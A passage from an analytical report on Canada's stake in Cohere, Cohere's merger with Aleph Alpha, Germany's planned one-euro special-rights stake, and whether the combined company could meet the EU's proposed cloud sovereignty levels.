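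Some critics object to the government picking winners. They argue that officials can't know better than private investors which AI company will succeed, and that money for Cohere is money that other companies don't get. Private investors chose Cohere too, so Ottawa isn't backing a company that nobody else wanted. But a company that can raise billions privately may not need public money. The investment is easiest to justify if Cohere would otherwise have raised less or moved some of its growth abroad, and the government has published no evidence of either.

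Jim Balsillie, the former co-chief executive of BlackBerry maker Research in Motion, argued that the deal undermines the case for strategic government investment. His objection differs from that of people who oppose public stakes in general, because someone can support state investment in technology and still think that the government got a poor deal here, or that a secret contract makes the next investment harder to defend.

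According to Soltys, Lucy Hargreaves of Build Canada, a group that campaigns for pro-growth policies, pointed out that the government is starting to own, fund, regulate and buy from the same companies, which creates a conflict of interest. The conflict exists even if every official acts honestly. The innovation department had already bought North without competition. If investors value Cohere at 50 times its recurring revenue, a new federal contract worth C$1 million a year adds C$50 million to Cohere's value on paper and more than C$2 million to the government's stake. A rule that makes Cohere's products more expensive or less attractive lowers both.

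The government could reduce the conflict by having a separate body manage the shares, putting its AI contracts out to tender and publishing the main terms of the investment. Ottawa has said that Cohere will report regularly, but not how much of that reporting will be public. Solomon and Champagne both expect more investments of this kind, so the rules for this one are likely to serve as a model.

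Once Ottawa had decided to support Cohere with this much money, buying shares was, on balance, better than giving it another grant. It is much less clear that Ottawa should have spent C$1.6 billion on one company, and the case for doing so depends partly on terms that taxpayers can't see.

### Cohere's growth figures

Cohere reported that its annual recurring revenue grew by more than 165% in the year to the end of September 2026, and that its number of customers rose twentyfold in a year, to 300. They include Bell, the Royal Bank of Canada, TD Bank, Fujitsu, the accounting firm PwC and the German submarine maker TKMS.

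The announcement gave the growth rate but not the amount of revenue, which outsiders have to estimate from older figures. In August 2025 BetaKit reported that Cohere had recently passed $100 million in annualised revenue. An undated estimate in Sacra's *Cohere at $150M ARR* probably refers to later that year, since the figure for the end of 2025 was $240 million. Annualised revenue in September 2025, the starting point for the growth rate, was therefore probably between $100 million and $150 million.

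| Recurring revenue in September 2025 | In September 2026, after 165% growth | Change since the end of 2025 | $20.5 billion as a multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $265 million | +10% | 77 |
| $150 million | About $400 million | +66% | 52 |

In the first case, nearly all the growth happened in the last three months of 2025, and Cohere then barely grew while negotiating the merger and raising billions. In the second, it grew strongly throughout 2026. The annual growth rate is the same in both, so it can't be used to tell which is closer to the truth. Either way, growth has slowed from the 287% that Sacra estimates for 2025, as one would expect of a larger company. If the $20.5 billion includes Aleph Alpha, the multiples for Cohere alone are about a tenth lower.

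The customer figure raises another question. If revenue grew to 2.65 times its earlier level and the number of customers to 20 times, the average customer now pays 87% less than a year ago:

2.65 / 20 ≈ 0.13

Many of the new customers may have started with small contracts that will grow, which would be good for future revenue, though some may only be testing the products. A twentyfold rise to 300 customers means that Cohere had only about 15 in 2025, which is hard to believe because it had been selling access to its models for years. The figure probably includes only certain customers, such as those with large contracts or those using North.

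Neither figure measures losses. Sacra estimates that Cohere keeps 70% to 80% of its revenue after the direct costs of serving customers, because most of them run the models on their own hardware. That is a high margin for an AI company, but it doesn't account for research, training or most salaries. *Canadian taxpayers now own a part of Cohere AI* (Trinh, 2026) reports that Cohere plans to spend $4 billion, apparently in Canadian dollars, on research and infrastructure by the end of 2031. Spread evenly, this is about US$550 million a year, more than Cohere's recurring revenue on either estimate. Cohere will therefore probably lose money for several years, which is consistent with Gomez's target of making a profit by 2029.

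Cohere also didn't say how much of its revenue comes from governments, its own investors or its largest customers. According to Sacra, the United States' share of revenue fell from about 85% to about 55% in less than a year. If that is right, Cohere still earned most of its revenue in the United States, although its case for public money rests on giving other countries an alternative to American suppliers. Industry observers see the funding round as preparation for a stock market listing, according to the dpa report. A listing would require Cohere to publish audited accounts with its revenue, losses and main business risks.

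## Germany's one-euro stake and the governance safeguards

When the companies signed their agreement in September 2026, Cohere (2026) promised "unique governance safeguards tied to digital sovereignty" and investment in both home countries.

On 26 November the German digital ministry confirmed a Der Spiegel report that the federal government plans to take a stake in Cohere for a symbolic one euro. The finance ministry has approved the purchase, and the stake carries far-reaching special rights, according to *Deutsch-kanadische Kooperation*. A digital ministry spokesperson said Germany would receive "concrete governance guarantees" that secure the goal of digital sovereignty. Cohere used similar wording in September, so both statements probably refer to the same arrangement. If so, the companies and the government had agreed on at least its outline before the merger contract was signed.

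The government has a practical interest in such rights because Cohere is supposed to supply AI for public administration, defence, energy, telecommunications and health care. Changing suppliers in these areas is slow, and a hostile owner could do real damage.

### What one euro buys

If Cohere's funding round reaches its target, the company will be worth about US$25.4 billion, or €22 billion. It would need 22 billion shares for each to cost a euro, far more than a start-up normally has. So Germany is almost certainly not buying an ordinary share at the price other investors paid in October. Cohere is probably creating a special share for the state, or selling it an ordinary one at a token price and putting the state's rights in a separate contract.

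One euro is the minimum face value of a share in a German GmbH, so the state may end up with a share in a German subsidiary, perhaps Aleph Alpha itself, although the ministry and dpa describe the stake as one in Cohere. Rights in a subsidiary could protect the research in Heidelberg and the contracts with German authorities, but they would give Germany little say over a sale of the parent company.

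The finance ministry had to approve even a one-euro purchase because the federal budget code requires its consent before the state buys shares in a company. Under the code, the state should take a stake only if it has an important interest in doing so and gets appropriate influence, particularly on the supervisory board or a similar body. The approval is therefore weak evidence that Germany will have some role in overseeing Cohere.

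A larger stake would be a different kind of decision because it would require substantial spending. *1-Euro-Beteiligung* (2026) calls the stake under review considerably larger and links it to the federal budget, but dpa's report gives no amount. At the October price, each 1% of Cohere would cost about €220 million, and a stake the size of Canada's, about 4.5%, would cost roughly €1 billion. That would give Germany a share of any profit but, as with Canada's stake, hardly any control beyond the power to withhold staged payments, which a one-euro stake does not provide.

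### How special rights work

An ordinary shareholder's influence depends on how many shares they hold. A share with special rights, often called a golden share, gives its holder influence that doesn't depend on that number. For example, when the Japanese company Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel in 2025, the American government received a golden share that lets it veto certain decisions, including moving the headquarters out of Pittsburgh.

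Germany's rights can be written into the company's articles (its basic rules) or into a contract. Articles give stronger protection because they bind every later shareholder, and under Canadian company law, holders of a special class of shares can normally vote separately on any change to that class's rights. A contract binds only those who signed it, so if Cohere sold its models to another company and then broke its contract with Germany, the government would have a claim against Cohere but not necessarily against the new owner.

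Five rights are common in such arrangements. The dpa report doesn't itemise Germany's, so it is unclear which of these Germany will have.

| Right | What it would let Germany do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Veto over a sale | Stop a buyer from taking control of Cohere | May not cover a minority stake |
| Veto over moving the headquarters | Keep the Berlin headquarters open | Senior managers can leave while the address stays |
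| Veto over transfers of technology | Stop Cohere from selling or licensing models and patents to outsiders | Difficult to monitor |
| Board seat | Take part in major decisions | One vote among several |
| Information rights | Learn early about a planned sale or closure | No power to prevent it |

A board seat also gives the German government less power than it might seem, because directors under Canadian law owe their duty to the company, not to the shareholder who nominated them. A director chosen by the government couldn't vote against a good offer just because the government disliked the buyer, and might not be allowed to tell the government about the offer.

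The veto over technology would be the hardest to write. An employee can copy a model's weights in minutes, so Germany would need the right to inspect Cohere's systems to check that nobody had moved them. The merger also depends on engineers in Toronto using research from Heidelberg, so a ban on taking German technology out of Germany would defeat much of the merger's purpose. A workable veto would have to cover transfers to other companies but allow transfers within Cohere.

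### Enforcing Cohere's promises to Germany

The digital ministry's spokesperson also said Cohere would help make Germany more competitive in AI and would secure jobs, research and development, and investment there. The published statement contains no numbers or deadlines. Some of Canada's conditions have both, including 1,000 new technical jobs by 2030.

Jobs are the easiest of these to check. Aleph Alpha had about 200 employees in April 2026, so a promise to keep at least that many in Germany would be clear enough for a court to enforce. The penalty would have to be high to deter cuts. Aleph Alpha spent €32.0 million on staff in 2025. If it had about 250 employees before the job cuts of early 2026, each cost about €128,000 a year. If Cohere had to pay €50,000 a year for every missing job, it would still save about €78,000 a year for each job it cut.

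The strength of a promise on research depends on what counts as research. Cohere could count the work of adapting a model to a customer's files, which it would have to do anyway. It could also count projects funded by the Dieter Schwarz Foundation's €300 million grant to Aleph Alpha Research, and so meet part of the promise without spending its own money. A minimum amount from Cohere's own funds and a rule that certain projects must be led from Heidelberg would protect Germany better.

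Investment raises a similar problem, because Cohere will probably rent computing power from STACKIT instead of building its own data centres in Germany. The rent would be spent in Germany, but it is a running cost that Cohere can stop paying when the rental agreement ends. An auditor could easily check the total once the contract said whether rent counted as investment.

The promise to make Germany more competitive is practically unenforceable. No court could say how competitive German AI would have been without Cohere.

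Even a precise promise is of little use if Germany can't enforce it against a company led from Toronto. If the promises are in Cohere's articles and the parent company is Canadian, the government would probably have to go to a Canadian court. A contract could instead give jurisdiction to German courts, but Germany might then need a Canadian court to recognise their judgment. Arbitration would be simpler, since Canada and Germany are both parties to the New York Convention, which requires their courts to enforce most foreign arbitration awards.

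Germany would also have to prove its losses from a broken promise. An investor can point to a fall in the share price, but a one-euro stake can lose one euro at most. A contract with fixed penalties would avoid this problem, as would a clause that lets a court order Cohere to keep a promise, though judges are usually reluctant to force a company to run a research centre.

Outside the courts, the government can put pressure on Cohere mainly as a customer. It could write the same commitments into its software contracts, for example with a right to end the contract if support staff leave Germany. It can't simply threaten to give future orders to a competitor, because procurement law restricts how it chooses suppliers. It also has little leverage while German authorities buy little from Cohere.

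The two governments' conditions could also conflict. Ottawa and Berlin both want research jobs, and if Cohere has to cut costs, it may have to break its promise to one country to keep its promise to the other. Canada would then have more leverage if it still had payments to make.

### An American bid in 2028

Suppose that in 2028 a large American cloud company offers to buy all of Cohere for $50 billion, about twice the October valuation. For simplicity, this example assumes that the funding round reached its target and that the owners' shares haven't changed since.

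Most owners would want to accept the offer. Aleph Alpha's former shareholders, with about 8% of the company, would receive $4 billion. Canada would get about $2.25 billion, roughly twice what it paid. Germany, which would get about two euros, is the only one of these owners with no financial reason to agree, so a threat to use its veto, if it has one, would be credible.

Without a veto, ordinary votes would not be enough to stop the sale. A takeover of a Canadian company often needs approval from two-thirds of the votes cast, so opponents need more than a third to block it. Even if Aleph Alpha's former owners, Canada and Schwarz Group (through its new investment) all gave up their profit and voted no, they would together have only about 14.5%.

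Commerzbank shows the limits of an ordinary stake. The German state owns 12% of the bank and is its second-largest shareholder, according to Teraz.sk's *Nemecká vláda nepredá svoj podiel v Commerzbank* (2026). The Italian bank UniCredit has built up a large stake, and although the German government has refused to sell its shares, the other owners can still sell theirs.

Germany could also intervene through its investment screening, which covers indirect purchases. If Aleph Alpha still exists as a German company, an American buyer of Cohere could therefore face a review. In October 2026, the government used this power to stop the Chinese state-owned shipping group Cosco from buying 80% of Zippel, a Hamburg logistics company, on security grounds, according to The Munich Eye's *German government blocks sale of Hamburg logistics firm to Chinese company*. An American company would probably meet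 less suspicion, but the same law applies to it.

However, screening protects only the German part of the business. The buyer could offer to leave Aleph Alpha out of the deal. Germany would then keep a research centre in Heidelberg but lose its influence over the Command models and North, which German authorities may by then be using every day. Canada could block the whole sale under its own investment law, but that would be Ottawa's decision, and it would mean giving up a profit of more than $1 billion.

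A golden share with a veto over a sale would close this gap. Germany could block the sale or approve it on condition that the buyer kept German jobs and guaranteed updates to the models for ten years. But the American company might not need to buy Cohere. In 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of the AI start-up Inflection, including its chief executive, and paid to license its models, while Inflection remained a separate company.

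| What the American company does | German investment screening | Veto over a sale | Veto over technology transfers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys all of Cohere | Can protect the German subsidiary | Can stop the purchase | Can stop the buyer from taking the models out of Cohere |
| Buys 19% and supplies Cohere's computing power | Probably doesn't apply | Depends on whether it covers minority stakes | Applies only if Cohere hands over technology |
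| Licenses the models and hires the researchers | Probably doesn't apply | Doesn't apply | Can stop the licence but not the hiring |

Special rights cannot stop researchers from changing jobs, and many of the people who could build Cohere's next model would appeal to American employers.

A veto would also be of little use if Cohere were running out of money and the American offer were the only one. Germany could block the sale, but Cohere would then go bankrupt, and an administrator would sell what was left to pay its debts. For the veto to help, the government would need to find another buyer or put in money itself.

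A German authority that already runs a Cohere model on its own isolated machines could keep using it after a sale, but the new owner might offer updates only through its own cloud.

### The agreement on KNDS

By June 2026 Germany had also negotiated influence, at a much higher price, over KNDS, another company with a foreign partner. KNDS makes tanks and other land weapons and was formed in 2015 through the merger of France's Nexter Systems and Germany's Krauss-Maffei Wegmann. France and Germany agreed to hold equal stakes, according to AFP's *France, Germany reach deal on arms maker KNDS, paving way for IPO* (2026). Germany wants 40%, as government spokesperson Stefan Kornelius confirmed in *Offiziell* (2026). If France also holds 40%, the two states will together own 80% of the company.

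In their joint statement on KNDS (Bundesregierung, 2026), the governments said they would secure their rights "both as shareholders and as sovereign States". Shareholder rights come from owning a large part of the company, while sovereign rights protect the state's interests however many shares it owns. At KNDS, sovereign rights presumably include the "appropriate oversight of security matters" that the governments agreed on. Germany wants sovereign rights at Cohere too, but with almost no shares.

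Buying a stake for one euro is much cheaper and faster than the KNDS agreement, which was still conditional on the German parliament's budget approval, because it needs no noticeable budget. But France and Germany also agreed on equal governance rights at KNDS, and with 80% of the votes they could replace managers who ignored them. At Cohere, Germany could not outvote the other shareholders, so it would depend on the exact wording of its rights.

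Germany and France are also in similar positions at KNDS, with equal stakes and armies that buy its weapons. Germany and Canada are not in similar positions, because Canada is committing up to C$1.6 billion and the merged company will remain Canadian. Berlin can't expect equal treatment for one euro unless Cohere badly wants German political support and orders.

Cohere probably wants the safeguards. It bought Aleph Alpha largely to reach German public-sector customers, some of whom may hesitate to rely on a company that an American competitor could buy the following year. A German veto would reassure them and have almost no immediate downside for Cohere.

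### Would special rights deter investors?

Investors in start-ups make much of their money when another company buys the start-up, and the richest possible buyers of an AI company are American. A veto that keeps them out makes the shares less valuable. Suppose investors see a 30% chance that an American company will one day pay 40% more than Cohere would otherwise be worth. That chance adds 12% to the expected value of a share:

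0.30 × 0.40 = 0.12

If Germany were certain to block such a sale, investors who would otherwise pay €112 for a share should offer only €100, about 11% less. Cohere would have to issue more shares to raise the same amount, and its founders and employees would own less of the company.

The Court of Justice of the European Union has accepted a version of this argument. In 2007 it ruled against a German law that gave public shareholders special influence at Volkswagen, partly because the law could discourage investors from other EU countries. The court has allowed some special rights that protect essential services, if they are narrow and investors can challenge their use in court. It is uncertain whether these rulings would apply to rights that Germany negotiates with a Canadian company.

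There is little sign so far that the safeguards deterred Cohere's investors. Cohere announced them in September and sold shares in October at a valuation close to the one reported in April. This is only moderate evidence, because several of the investors have other reasons to support the company and Canada has its own interest in keeping American buyers away. The price might also have been higher without the safeguards.

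Even with a veto over a sale, investors can also sell their shares on the stock market once Cohere is listed. France and Germany said their agreement on KNDS could prepare the way for that company to list too. If the veto attracts customers Cohere would not otherwise have had, higher revenue could make up for the lost chance of an American takeover. In the example above, Cohere would need to be worth 12% more as an independent company for investors to break even.

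The cost therefore depends heavily on how the rights are written. A veto over a sale to a company outside Canada and the EU affects one possible event, and investors can estimate what it is worth. A vague right to object to anything that endangers "digital sovereignty" would be much worse for them, since a future government could use it in disputes over prices, layoffs or the choice of cloud supplier. The investors in the October round may have seen the terms before they signed. Stock market investors will need to see them too, and a company normally has to disclose such rights in its listing prospectus.

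## Whether the combined company counts as sovereign in Europe

When Cohere and Aleph Alpha presented their plan in April 2026, the people involved promised that the new company would respect European wishes on sovereignty. Heise pointed out that no standard rules yet defined what that meant. On 3 June the European Commission proposed such rules in a draft regulation, the Cloud and AI Development Act.

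The act is not yet law, and a briefing last updated on 18 November, European Parliament Research's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026), lists it as legislation in progress. Parliament and the member states' governments, which have an equal say, must agree on it, according to the European Parliament's *Cloud and AI Development Act*. Several EU organisations support the proposal, while critics, most of them from outside the EU, call it discriminatory. The Commission's budget plan assumes a start-up phase from 2028 to 2030, so the rules could change considerably before a German authority has to apply them.

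### The four levels

The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) responds to Europe's dependence on foreign cloud companies. Three non-EU companies control more than 70% of the European cloud market, and EU providers' share fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022. The regulation would sort cloud services into four "Union assurance levels" and require public bodies to buy only services that have one.

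Level 1 would be the minimum. Each member state would also identify the public activities that matter for public order, in areas such as health, energy, justice and defence, and assign them level 2, 3 or 4. The Commission expects most public services not to need the highest levels. An authority could ignore the levels if no adequate recognised service existed, if a similar tender in the past year had brought no suitable bids, or if compliance would cost far too much.

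The criteria are in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026). At every level, the provider must have its legal seat in the EU and generally keep its infrastructure and customers' data there. The main differences are these:

| Level | Control from outside the EU | Staff | Software from outside the EU | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
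| 1 | Allowed, with one condition on the reporting of software flaws | No nationality rule | No special rule | The provider |
| 2 | Allowed, if the owner can't read data, disrupt the service or impose foreign sanctions | In the EU, with EU citizens available on request | Code audits, protection against remote tampering and a plan for replacing the software | An independent auditor |
| 3 | Banned, except from countries the Commission has recognised | EU citizens | As at level 2 | An independent auditor |
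| 4 | Banned | EU citizens | No outside control over the software's development | An independent auditor |

*PwC and Cohere form an enterprise AI alliance, launching first in Canada* (Stan, 2026) summarises the highest level as EU ownership and control, EU-national staff and independence from foreign jurisdiction. In the Commission's text, however, the rules on staff and control begin at level 3, and the test is control rather than ownership. Control means the ability to exercise decisive influence over a company, directly or through other companies, so a foreign investor with a small stake and no special rights would not disqualify a provider. Auditors would trace shareholdings to their ultimate owners and check who appoints the board, who can veto strategic decisions, and whether anyone has influence through loans or supply contracts.

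(The European Commission also has a separate Cloud Sovereignty Framework, with its own scale that starts at SEAL-0. A SEAL rating is not one of the act's levels.)

### Which levels the combined company could reach

Whether the service counts as sovereign depends on which company sells it. Cohere could not qualify even for level 1, because it has promised the Canadian government to remain a Canadian corporation, and a second headquarters in Berlin doesn't change that. It would have to sell through a German subsidiary, which could be Aleph Alpha if it survives the merger as a German company. For level 2 and above, auditors would check that the subsidiary has its registered office, central administration and main establishment in the EU, and does its banking and accounting only there. Cohere would therefore have to leave the subsidiary with real management of its own.

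Level 1 should then be easy to meet. Its only condition on foreign control is that the owner's home country must not require companies to report software flaws to the government before anyone is known to have exploited them. China has such a rule, but Canada has no comparable one.

The combined company could plausibly reach Level 2, but it would take work. The subsidiary would have to prove to an auditor that the Toronto head office can't read customers' data or switch off the service. Support would have to be handled entirely within the EU, so an engineer in Toronto could not log in to fix a fault. Cohere also could not use data from the service to train its models. With Aleph Alpha's staff in Germany, the combined company could meet these conditions much more easily than Cohere could have alone.

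The subsidiary fails at level 3 because a Canadian company controls it. Cohere's existing owners would reportedly hold 90% of the shares, but the parent would still be a legal entity outside the EU even if Europeans held every share in Cohere. Germany's planned special rights don't solve this either, because they would only let it block certain decisions, and the Canadian parent would still control everything else.

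The merger gives Cohere the German company and staff it needs for level 2. Aleph Alpha, whose largest known shareholder was German, could plausibly have applied for level 3 or 4 on its own, but it loses that chance by merging.

The stakes that Nvidia and the Saudi-backed Prosperity7 hold in Cohere make little difference at present, because the Canadian parent already rules out level 3. The sizes of the stakes are not public, but a minority stake without a veto would rarely give decisive influence. The stakes would matter if the Commission recognised Canada, because the exception covers only control from the recognised country. An auditor would then have to check whether an American or Saudi investor could block Cohere's strategic decisions. Cohere's dependence on Nvidia's chips would probably not count against it, since the criteria do not cover hardware.

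The prospects are better if STACKIT is the provider and a Cohere model is only one component. STACKIT has a German owner, so it could aim for level 3 or 4. At level 3, the ban on foreign control also covers subcontractors, but only those that may need access to classified or sensitive information. Cohere could fall outside the ban by delivering the model without ever seeing the data.

CISPE, a trade association of European cloud companies, objects to this kind of arrangement in *Europe Takes a Tentative Step Towards Strategic Autonomy*, warning that an intermediary could "launder" a foreign-controlled service into one recognised at level 2, 3 or 4. Its members compete with foreign suppliers and have an interest in tighter rules, but the draft does seem to leave this gap. One limit is that, at level 3, outside companies providing technical support must also be free of non-EU control, so STACKIT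 would have to repair a Cohere system without Cohere's help. That is manageable for a model but much harder for a large platform such as North.

Level 4 would also require that no outside company control the design, maintenance and further development of the software. Cohere's own products fail this test almost by definition. An open-weight model might pass if STACKIT kept its own copy and maintained it. Kolibri is harder to classify because Aleph Alpha built it as a German company, but after the merger a Canadian parent would decide on its future versions.

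| Level | Cohere's German subsidiary sells the service | STACKIT sells it, with a Cohere model inside |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Very likely | Very likely |
| 2 | Plausible, after an audit | Plausible, after an audit |
| 3 | Only if the Commission recognises Canada | Possible, if Cohere has no access to sensitive data and provides no support |
| 4 | No | Very unlikely, except perhaps with an open-weight model that STACKIT maintains |

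It is also unclear how auditors would treat a language model. EU law defines software as computer code, and a model's weights are numbers, so they may not count as software. If they do, level 2 could require a code audit of the parts relevant to security. An auditor can read the program that runs the model but can learn very little from billions of weights about how the model will behave.

### An exception for allied countries

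Under Article 18 of the proposal, the Commission could recognise countries whose companies may apply for level 3. Canada looks like an obvious candidate, but it would have to meet six conditions, which do not include good relations with the EU.

- EU data protection law must recognise the country's protection of personal data as adequate. Canada has such a decision, though only for part of its economy.
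- The country must not use control over a provider to obtain non-personal data in ways that conflict with EU law.
- It must have no power to make the provider disrupt its service or apply sanctions, unless EU or national law accepts those sanctions as legitimate.
- It must not hold back state-of-the-art technology.
- Its market must be open to European cloud services.
- European companies must have equivalent access to its public cloud contracts.

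The condition on sanctions could be the hardest to meet. Canada has its own sanctions laws, which also bind Canadian companies abroad. Its sanctions lists overlap heavily with the EU's but are not identical, and almost any country with an independent foreign policy would fail a strict reading of the condition. Canada also has export controls, which could conflict with the condition on technology. The Commission would probably have to read both conditions generously to recognise any country.

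While preparing the act, the Commission held talks with countries including Japan, Switzerland and the United Kingdom, but its account of these talks doesn't mention Canada. Recognising a country would require an implementing act, on which member states vote in a committee. The Commission would have to suspend, amend or withdraw the implementing act if the country no longer met the conditions, so a new Canadian law could force an authority that relied on Cohere at level 3 to change suppliers. Even if Canada were recognised, Cohere's subsidiary would need staff with EU citizenship and the same safeguards against interference as at level 2.

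### Models that the customer runs

The act's purchasing rules cover authorities that buy cloud services, so they probably don't apply to models that run entirely on the customer's machines, although there is no exemption for such models. If the tax office from the earlier example buys a licence for a Cohere model and installs it on its own servers, it is buying software, and the four levels should not apply.

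The boundary is less clear if Cohere manages the machines in the tax office's basement, or if a state computing centre offers the model to hundreds of authorities through an internal cloud. An isolated cloud that another company runs would need a level.

The proposal has a much weaker rule for AI systems. In tenders for innovative systems, authorities would have to give some credit for a bidder's contribution to the European cloud and AI industry, such as the use of models developed in the EU. This credit may not decide the award. Research in Heidelberg could earn Cohere some of this credit, whoever owns the company.

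The act would therefore be strictest for systems run by the supplier and would hardly affect models that customers install themselves, the form of deployment on which Cohere built its business. An authority could be unable to buy a Cohere service at level 3 but still be free to install the same model itself.

### When an American court could demand the data

The concern about foreign control behind the act comes partly from laws such as the American CLOUD Act. Congress passed that law after Microsoft refused to give investigators emails stored in Ireland. It covers data in the "possession, custody, or control" of a provider of communication or remote computing services, but investigators still need a warrant or another valid order to get the data.

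The CLOUD Act applies only to companies already under American jurisdiction, and only to data they can obtain. Cohere is under American jurisdiction for at least part of its business, because it has a major office in San Francisco and apparently earns about half its revenue in the United States. If a case involved a German customer's data, a court would also consider whether the case had enough connection with Cohere's American business.

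Much then depends on who can retrieve the data. If staff in San Francisco can log in to a German customer's system, Cohere would find it hard to argue that it lacks control. If a German subsidiary holds the data and only its staff have access, Cohere has a better argument, though a court may ask whether the parent can order the subsidiary to deliver it. If the customer or STACKIT runs the model in isolation, Cohere has no data to hand over.

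American investors are a much smaller risk than American offices. Nvidia's shares in Cohere don't give it access to customers' data, and an order to Nvidia could only demand what Nvidia controls. A supplier such as CoreWeave is a more realistic target for such an order, because it runs Cohere's data centre in Ontario and controls the machines there.

European ownership doesn't remove the problem completely. Schwarz Group's Lidl chain has supermarkets in the United States, so American courts have power over part of the group. Those supermarkets presumably have no access to STACKIT's servers, which is a good defence. Cohere's German subsidiary could use the same defence if Cohere separates it just as strictly.

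Canadian courts are at least as relevant for Cohere. In 2025 an Ontario court upheld an order for the French cloud company OVHcloud to give Canadian police data stored on servers outside Canada, including in France. OVHcloud challenged the ruling. If Canadian courts will order this of a French company, they could also order it of one headquartered in Toronto. Such an order can put a company under contradictory duties, because the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally doesn't recognise a foreign order for personal data unless it rests on an international agreement, such as a treaty on legal assistance.

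### Personal data sent to Canada

The GDPR lets companies send personal data to Canada without further authorisation because the European Commission has decided that Canada protects such data adequately. The Commission made this decision in 2001 and confirmed it in January 2024.

The decision covers only recipients subject to Canada's federal privacy law for commercial organisations. Cohere should normally fall under that law because it processes data for business customers, but a Canadian ministry or university often would not. To send data to those recipients, the sender usually needs standard contractual clauses, which are terms the Commission has approved, and has to check whether Canadian law allows the recipient to comply with them.

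If an engineer in Toronto opens a taxpayer's letter on a server in Germany, European regulators treat this as a transfer of data to Canada, even though no one sent a file. If Cohere then passes the letter to an American cloud company, the adequacy decision for Canada doesn't settle whether the data is still protected, so the tax office has to assess that step as well. The tax office also needs a contract that limits what Cohere may do with the data.

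The Cloud and AI Development Act would be stricter than the GDPR, which allows data to leave the EU if it remains protected. From level 1 upwards, the act would require a public customer's data to stay in the EU unless the customer explicitly requested otherwise. A Cohere service that sent the tax office's letters to Toronto could therefore comply with the GDPR and still fail to meet the act's lowest level.

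### The Dutch government's decision on Solvinity

Ownership can matter a great deal even before the act exists. In May 2026, Stan reports, the Dutch investment screening bureau blocked the American IT company Kyndryl from buying Solvinity, a Dutch cloud provider, for €100 million. Solvinity runs systems behind DigiD, the national login that Dutch residents use for taxes, health insurance and other public services. The objection concerned how American ownership would affect DigiD.

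A sale would initially have changed only the owner, leaving the servers in place and the engineers and contracts the same. The authorities considered the change of owner reason enough to stop the sale. Promises about data location would not have met their objection, because Washington could have given an American parent orders.

The Canadian purchase of Aleph Alpha, which Germany supports, differs from the Solvinity case in both the buyer's country and the supplier's role. The buyer is Canadian rather than American. Solvinity operates a live system that millions of people need every day and that the state can't replace quickly, which is largely why ownership decided that case. Aleph Alpha mostly provides software, some of which its customers run themselves.

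### The owner or the operator

The Commission's text partly supports defining sovereignty by ownership. The Commission argues that "sovereign" versions of foreign cloud services don't solve the main problem, because the provider is still subject to foreign laws and someone abroad can still disrupt the service. A contract can't override an order from a government that has authority over the supplier.

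Cohere, by contrast, judges sovereignty by how much control the customer has. On this view, a public authority that has its own copy of a Canadian company's model depends less on its supplier than one that uses a model hosted on a German company's servers.

The two views give different results when something goes wrong with the supplier.

| Event | European-owned service that only the supplier can run | Cohere model that the authority runs itself |
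|---|---|---|
| An American company buys the supplier | The new owner gains control of the live system, unless the government blocks the sale | The existing copy keeps working, and the new owner decides on later versions |
| A foreign government imposes sanctions on the supplier | The service may fail if it needs that country's software, chips or banks | The existing copy keeps working, but support may end |
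| A foreign government orders the supplier to stop updates | It has little direct power over the supplier | The existing copy keeps working but becomes outdated |

If a provider is sold, an authority's own copy protects the authority better at first than the ownership rule does. European owners can sell too, as Aleph Alpha's did and Solvinity's tried to do. The ownership rule helps only if the government can stop the sale or the authority can switch in time. Under the act, a provider would have to report a change of owner and could lose its level, but an authority might then need up to a year to move.

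The risk of **sanctions** is also a short-term reason for a customer to run its own copy. A European supplier under American sanctions could lose access to American software updates and replacement chips, and the act's criteria don't cover hardware. An authority with its own machines would eventually have the same problem, but it could keep working until something broke.

The best argument for European ownership is that Ottawa could order Cohere to stop updates, while it would have far less power over a purely European company. The effect of such an order would depend on the product. A model that summarises letters can work for a year or two without changes, although its knowledge gets old. North connects to a customer's files and other software, so it needs security fixes much sooner, sometimes within days. An authority that could replace neither the fixes nor North itself would have to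 take North off the network, where it would lose much of its usefulness.

Foreign competitors of American customers experienced a harsher version of this in June 2026. Mondaq's *EU's Data Sovereignty Response to US AI Bans* reports that a leading American AI model suddenly became unavailable nine days after the Commission presented its plans. The date fits Anthropic's withdrawal of Mythos and Fable after the White House order. Customers abroad lost the models themselves, not just updates, because they never had copies. Both Cohere and supporters of European ownership can cite the case for their own arguments.

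Customer control requires a licence that continues after a dispute, software that can start without authorisation from a server in Toronto, and people who can maintain it. If the licence runs for one year, as it did in Ottawa's first published contract with Cohere, the authority can lose the right to use a model that still works. Command A+ is safer than most Cohere products in this respect because its Apache licence is irrevocable.

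Baden-Württemberg faced a mild version of the test when Aleph Alpha left the F13 project. Aleph Alpha was a German company at the time, but that didn't stop it from leaving. The state managed without the company because it had the software and could pay people to develop it.

*The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (Irion and Warso, 2026) criticises the act on similar grounds. It argues that the act treats dependence mainly as an information security problem and is more likely to preserve the status quo than to help build open-source European technology that works across suppliers. An authority could follow every rule at level 4 and still be unable to leave its European supplier.

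Customer control is the better test of sovereignty for software that an authority can run without the supplier, because the test still works when the supplier's owner changes. Ownership matters more when the supplier operates the service, because the owner can act before the customer has time to respond. A German authority therefore has a reasonable claim to sovereignty if it installs a Cohere model under a lasting licence and has a tested plan for replacing it. If it rents the same model from Cohere, it depends on a Canadian company, and the company's Berlin address does little to reduce that dependence.

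## Competition for sovereign enterprise AI

Most of the AI models that German companies use come from American suppliers, according to a survey of 603 companies by the industry association Bitkom, reported in the Global Times (环球时报) article *德国退出示范项目，因为欧洲“AI独苗”靠不住？* (2026). Cohere and Aleph Alpha therefore have to win customers from much larger rivals. They also compete with Mistral of Paris, which makes a very similar offer, and with models that customers can run without paying any developer.

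### Mistral

Three former researchers from Google DeepMind and Meta founded Mistral in April 2023. Like Cohere, it sells models that customers can run on their own servers. In September 2026 it raised €3 billion at a post-money valuation of more than €21 billion, according to Mistral's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*. Samsung Electronics led the round with the EU-backed Scaleup Europe Fund and existing investor PSG Equity.

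Mistral's revenue has grown quickly. Asplund, in *$400M/year Napoleon of sovereign AI*, estimates its annual recurring revenue at $400 million in January 2026. Landauro and Howcroft, in *French AI company Mistral hits $24 billion valuation in funding round*, report that Mistral's finance chief, Johan Bergqvist, expected $1 billion by the end of the year.

| | Cohere with Aleph Alpha | Mistral |
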